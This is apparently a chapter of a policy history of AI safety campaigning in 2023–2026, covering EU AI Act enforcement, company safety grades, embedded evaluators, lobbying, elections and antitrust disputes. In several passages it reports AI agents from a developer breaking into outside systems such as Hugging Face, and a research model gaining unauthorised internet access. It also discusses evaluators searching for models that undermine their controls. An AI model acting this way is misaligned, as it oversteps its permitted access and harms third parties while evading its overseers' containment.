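By then European politics had turned towards cutting rules. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that companies had pressed for a delay and that the US government's mission to the EU had written against the Code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify several technology laws. Talks on the AI part failed at first, partly because the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to free industrial AI from what he called a corset. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that his coalition partner opposed him. Parliament and Council approved a final version in June 2026.

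The omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. These rules on uses, which were central to the 2021 draft, have yet to take effect, while the duties on general-purpose models, which campaigners fought to add, kept their timetable and are in force. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

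On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules through its AI Office. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the office can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrections, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Britain's AI institute has about three times as many technical experts but none of these powers.

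The enforcement powers took effect days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its authority more actively. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) points out that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. By October Uuk was reporting criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

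### Access, money and results

In about the first ten months of 2023, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of Parliament were more accessible, but industry still had 185 of their 277 meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the corporate share at the Commission for the whole year at 78%, compared with about 87% in the earlier count. These figures come from registers that record who met whom, but not what anyone said or whether the lobbying worked.

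Spending was even more lopsided. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. The Future of Life Institute declared €446,619 for EU advocacy in 2024, a figure Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* takes from the institute's own statement. The companies' total was nearly 80 times as large, though it also covered lobbying on competition, privacy and much else. The Future Society, another nonprofit active on the Act, had a total budget of about €2 million in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. Nonprofits no longer have to declare what they spend on lobbying, so a full comparison is impossible.

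The institute's results were remarkable given those odds. It started work before most companies had reason to care about the subject, and it proposed draft articles rather than raising alarm. ChatGPT's release then did more to persuade legislators than any position paper could. The Council's disclaimer might well have survived if ChatGPT had not appeared, and Parliament might have acted after the release even without the institute's involvement. The documents are not enough to settle this, but they show that the institute was asking developers to assess foreseeable misuse and new risks in 2022, when few others in Brussels were, and that the law contains a recognisable version of that duty.

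Legislation could also bind companies such as Meta without their agreement, which neither the letter-writers nor the British could do. Campaigners needed majorities in the European Parliament and the Council, and the resulting law applies to any company, American or Chinese, that wants to sell a model to the EU's about 450 million people. Persuading critical states abroad became less urgent once their companies had to comply in order to sell there. But the voting rules also gave opponents a way to stop the law, because four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France, Germany and Italy represented about 47% and needed only one more government to join them.

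The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market, which is close to what Microsoft had requested in 2023. (Product laws often exempt research, so the clause may not be a result of Microsoft's request.) OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so it is still unsettled whether the Act covers such a case, despite Henna Virkkunen's assurances. Removing that doubt would mean reopening the Act, and after the omnibus, campaigners have some reason to fear what else legislators would change.

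## Pressure on AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Campaigners can also take their demands directly to the companies. Only a few firms can train a frontier model, and a chief executive can stop a training run in an afternoon, whereas the EU took three years to pass the AI Act. These firms depend on researchers who could work elsewhere and customers who could switch. They have also made public promises, so campaigners can shame them for falling short of their own standards. Such criticism has an audience, since 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

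### Staff as campaigners

In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. By June Google had said it would let the contract lapse and had published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The campaign took about three months, but it changed policy only at Google, and the Pentagon found other contractors.

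Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help protect national security. By then staff protest had become riskier. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Employees at AI companies have also campaigned for the freedom to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, on pain of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to:

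- stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

No leading company adopted all four, but California made part of the idea law in 2025 by protecting frontier-company employees who report catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require managers to heed those reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

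### Grades and audits

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling superhuman systems, and the institute averaged their grades.

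| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- |

No company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman systems. The index gives executives grades to compete over, and several rose in five months, though the indicators and the panel also changed slightly. The grades mostly reward what companies disclose. The two companies with the highest grades in December were also the two that reported in 2026 that their agents had broken into other firms' systems. They may look harder for such incidents and disclose more of them, but a C+ evidently did not mean a company could contain its models. The institute also campaigns against these companies, which makes its grades easier for them to dismiss.

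Audits of the Seoul promises have a firmer basis because the companies wrote down what they would do. By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so most of the shortfall came from measures that no company had adopted.

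In May 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing its framework, and xAI published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. Google maintained that it had kept them, which it could do because they set no date for publishing test results on a particular model.

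### Protests, boycotts and lawsuits

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind, asking Hassabis to say that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did too. Neither company met the strikers' demands. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, but he was answering an interviewer's question, and that condition meant he was committing to little.

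A boycott got a quicker response. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 by attacking the $25 million in political donations that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman had made to a committee aligned with President Trump. The campaign grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. Within days, OpenAI amended the contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, though its own employees were also protesting, so the boycott was not the only pressure on the company. The boycott was also about surveillance and war, and nobody has yet persuaded as many customers to leave over the risk of losing control of AI.

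Lawsuits have likewise worked best where there is a victim. Families of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025. Character.AI later barred minors from open-ended chats, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That suit will test whether a court can punish a company for poor containment when the harm was to computers.

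The threat of legal action can also change how a company is run. When OpenAI wanted to restructure as an ordinary business, former employees and others, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to intervene. These officials enforce charity law, and a charity controlled OpenAI. The settlement that October kept the charity in control and confirmed that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model.

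### Did a letter put evaluators inside the companies?

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 experts, including Hinton, Russell and Narayanan, called on every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it. Their letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set five conditions: independence, several organisations with different expertise, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's senior risk staff. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced such evaluators.

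Anthropic and OpenAI pledged the access six days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused their pledges. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise on 12 September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same", in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). The letter begins by welcoming these pledges, along with posts by Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

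Amodei gave other reasons, including the July break-in and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He also said the 2023 pause letter was premature because models at the time could not act as coherent agents.

Evaluators nonetheless had a remedy ready when the executives wanted one. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, had examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 28 July, after the summer's incidents, METR set out what access an outside investigation would need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that the usual arrangement was inadequate because outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release,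 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone wrong much earlier.

The letter could still have influenced the terms. Anthropic published its terms first, on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave a METR team "employee-like" access and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Accenture is an odd choice by the letter's standards because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and the letter excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the company.

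OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models) as its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward).

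Transluce published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, from early December, to a few models and their raw written reasoning, and accept no payment. OpenAI approves the staff involved, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may say publicly what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo Research warns that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report.

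Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's conversations are limited to staff OpenAI has approved, unless its assessors involve the company first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

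*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised to use outside evaluators, and that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic cited both the Accord and its own pledge. So at least two things other than the letter, the Accord and the pledges, could explain what the companies did, and OpenAI's terms do not meet the letter's central condition. The clearest sign of the letter's influence is that Transluce will report its working conditions using a standard the letter recommended, but METR had already used that standard in May. The letter gave critics a useful, detailed list to hold against the companies, but there is little evidence that it influenced either of them. Some signatories also worked for Transluce and METR, so they were asking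 for access that their own employers later received.

### What the evaluators can establish

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but contradicted the company by judging it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not prevent METR from publishing the review.

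Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence, readers who previously had to trust Anthropic's judgement now have to trust METR's.

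Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR has not earned that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can send METR away whenever it likes. The second objection is stronger, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Social ties, by contrast, are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR's willingness to dispute the threshold is some evidence against capture.

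Cotra (2026) raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors check claims against a standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators start certifying companies now, they may give official-looking approval to guesswork. Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence so that researchers can develop standards, but Anthropic's redactions prevent this.

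### Pauses and dismissals

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI twice did some of what campaigners had been asking for since 2023. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, frontier training no longer had live internet access. OpenAI paused both times to fix failures, and resumed when it judged the fixes complete.

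Anthropic's delay is closer to a voluntary limit. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That would barely slow the industry, but the delay shows that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, which its rivals often deny.

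On 9 October, however, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. According to the Associated Press, the researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

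Outsiders cannot see the investigation, so they can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Both accounts could be partly right, if OpenAI enforced a real policy against people whose work required them to test its limits. The effect on colleagues is the same either way. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and when OpenAI's new assessors arrived five weeks later, the employees they met had watched this happen.

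### When a promise binds rivals

Promises can spread quickly between companies that watch each other. Sam Altman matched Dario Amodei's promise of "employee-like access" within hours, much as Cass Sunstein's idea of a norm bandwagon would predict, because agreeing was easy and silence would have looked bad. OpenAI then delivered less than the phrase implied, but it felt obliged to explain the difference, which suggests that it recognised some standard.

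A company's safety commitment tends to weaken when its rivals don't share it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its longstanding commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because people in a hurry to release something will always find a reason why it doesn't.

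Companies can try to solve this by making promises together. The White House Accord is a one-page joint promise that Trump called "morally binding", but it leaves the signatories to police themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a shared body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis proposed it in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. That organisation has power over brokers because the law requires most of them to join. A purely voluntary version could not compel a company that stayed out. Chatbot subscribers have also already sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' talk of slowing down was an illegal agreement.

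California has gone furthest in turning promises into obligations. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still write their own frameworks and may change the thresholds in them, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

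## Governments, companies and investors who resist limits, 2023 to 2026

In 2024, Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The weaker frontier AI law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure.

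Bloomfield's theory in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* predicts this kind of result, because it holds that defenders of existing practice have the advantage. In the United States, existing practice was to have almost no rules on AI. A bill has to pass two chambers and be signed, and opponents can stop it at any of those steps. Russia had a similar advantage in the CCW. Delay also helps developers, who can train several generations of models while legislators debate.

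Once states began to pass AI laws, the difficulty of getting legislation through Congress began to protect those laws, much as the difficulty of changing the whaling moratorium had protected it. Companies now needed a majority in Congress to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed that December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

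Opponents can also use an existing law as an argument against the next one. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York City's council why the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to ten AI bills. The Chamber warned of a patchwork of local rules and of definitions broad enough to cover ordinary customer-service software. It also suggested that the bills might be unnecessary because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law.

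Bloomfield's account fits some opponents badly because they are promoting a norm of their own. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His argument has the moral element that Finnemore and Sikkink look for in a norm, since it praises those who build quickly and blames those who delay them. Clifford Bob's account of two rival campaigns therefore describes Andreessen better than Bloomfield's account of a defender.

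### The case against limits

Andreessen's argument about lives deserves a serious answer. Even Dario Amodei, who supports limits, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects AI to bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about a million more deaths.

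Most proposed limits would not affect specialised medical software, which partly answers the objection that limits would delay medical advances. This answer is weaker for a halt in all frontier training, because scientists increasingly use general-purpose models too. Supporters of a halt have to argue that it would only postpone the benefits, while losing control of AI could prevent them permanently. Whether the delay is justified then depends on how likely loss of control is, and on whether researchers would use the time to make it less likely.

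Opponents of limits who cite competition with China argue that if the United States paused, Chinese companies would still build dangerous AI somewhat later, and the United States would have given up a military and economic lead for nothing. This is a strong objection to unilateral limits but not to reciprocal ones, which is why campaigners want an international agreement. The Trump administration has also applied the argument inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were much more powerful than those the export rules had allowed.

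Other critics fear that limits would entrench the companies that already lead. A large company can pay for audits and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a regulator may come to depend on the firms it knows. When Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. California's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An exemption would not solve the problem if governments froze frontier development, because the companies ahead at the time would stay ahead.

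Defenders of open models similarly object that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be too risky if a law held developers responsible for every later use. Once the weights are published, anyone can run, study and modify the model without permission. That lets universities and small companies work independently of a few suppliers, but it also means the developer can't control what others do with the model. Supporters of limits reply that publication is irreversible. If someone removes the safeguards from a model that can help make a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. This argument supports testing the most capable models before their weights are published, but gives little reason to restrict the rest.

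LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor object that legislators would be acting on unproven forecasts, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for training, has called the fears overblown. Amodei replies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for lawmakers to wait. He writes that in about four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This progress means that a law that takes three years to pass will apply to very different systems from those its drafters knew, though it does not prove that catastrophe is likely. It therefore makes sense to tie duties to abilities that testers can measure when the law is applied.

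Some opponents of limits have weakened their case by overstating it. In written evidence to Britain's House of Lords in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had effectively solved the problem of AI models being black boxes, but researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside a large model.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Company lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, though this was much less than the $24 million Meta spent on lobbying on all subjects.

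In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it began with around $100 million. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman were also among the largest donors.

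The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour rules it opposes and rewarding allies in both parties. Such a fund can influence even legislators it never advertises against, if they believe it could end their careers.

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent heavily to defend him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter.

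After that, Leading the Future became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. These are some of the races where the two camps took a risk. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

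| Race | Leading the Future network | Groups wanting stronger rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
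| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |

AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. White's headline figure overstates the AI industry's defeat because it includes cryptocurrency spending. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

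The results do not clearly show what voters think about frontier AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success in winning Congress to anger about data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can object to a data centre's electricity use without having any opinion on superintelligence. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) found that other wealthy donors lost widely the same night, and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost too. The safest conclusion is that the money failed to make supporting AI rules look likely to end a politician's career. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

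### Washington, from Paris to the UN

The US government extended its opposition to AI limits into foreign policy in February 2025. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned foreign governments against tightening rules on American technology companies, and suggested that people should ask who would benefit when large incumbents call for safety regulation. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

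Trump made the same case a year later, after the summer's incidents and calls from several company leaders for a slower pace. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said he would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks.

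*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump also compared people who fear AI with those who had warned about global warming. Altman and Amodei, who head two of the companies that the American government would have limited, were due to brief the Security Council the next day, so the government was less supportive of limits than they were.

Trump has opposed rules that would bind his own government or let foreigners judge American companies, but he has kept wide discretion to act against a company himself. In a post calling the existential threat a "hoax", he wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and he singled out Amodei. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The voluntary White House Accord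 followed a week after the UN speech.

### China

China accepts the forums that the United States rejects. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Since August 2023, China has also required companies offering generative AI that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, although much of this concerns political content.

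China has been more reluctant to accept specific limits from outside. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the 2024 Seoul statement on shared risk thresholds, and that September it declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI that about 60 countries supported. Neither China nor the United States supported the call for binding safety measures that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries issued before the 2026 General Assembly.

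China's choice of the UN General Assembly as a forum is partly strategic, because developing countries hold a majority there and many of them share its view that access to AI is a matter of fairness. A cap on frontier capability could also keep China in second place while American export controls still restricted its access to chips. Yet China has accepted at least one precise limit. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This ruled out nothing that either country wanted to do, which probably explains why they could agree.

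Companies also commonly support some limits and resist others. OpenAI invited outside evaluators and Altman welcomed federal safety requirements, but the company had opposed the 2024 California bill and its president helped fund the campaign to override state laws. Anthropic asks for mandatory testing, yet it dropped its promise to stop training if safety fell behind. Such actors can be classified as entrepreneurs or antipreneurs only in relation to a specific proposed limit.

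### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff from several companies, who described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

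The plaintiffs object to rivals restraining one another by private agreement. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the campaigners' worst fear, saying that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through self-serving deals.

To win, the four subscribers must first prove that there was an agreement. Executives who endorse each other's essays may hold the same opinion independently, and a promise to admit evaluators does not reduce anyone's output. If the court did find an agreement to slow down, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court held that a defendant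 may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In early October, Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court hearing the AI case had not yet certified a class, so the four were not yet suing on behalf of other subscribers.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government in his essay for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman replied that the work need not wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The companies later sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity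 of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Some critics of big technology companies, who rarely side with the administration, agreed with it on this issue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Some senators supported an AI exemption and tried to add one to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered whether existing law already allows safety cooperation between competitors or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. The agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026.

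Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work without an antitrust exemption than the debate suggests. Sharing research on how to contain an AI agent is much safer legally than agreeing when to train the next model. Anthropic's six-week delay, which it announced as its own decision, carries even less legal risk.

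Voluntary restraint is therefore hard for campaigners to secure. The law clearly allows a company to stop alone, but executives say that competition makes this pointless. They would rather stop together, but that might get them sued. Legislation would remove the conflict, because companies that slow down to obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

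## Disputes over campaigners' funding and industry ties, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of limits on AI also attack the people who propose them, usually over money. They make four accusations, often in the same article:

- campaign groups depend on a few donors who share one philosophy;
- they are too close to AI companies, above all Anthropic;
- they gained influence nobody voted for by getting their people into government offices;
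- they serve big companies that would gain from regulation.

The warnings about AI could be correct even if all four accusations were true, because a campaigner's funding doesn't affect how dangerous a model is. But few legislators can check the warnings themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it is reasonable to consider funding when doing so.

### The donors

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. Its members took the risk of extinction from AI seriously early on. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

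| Donor | Source of the money | Amounts | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
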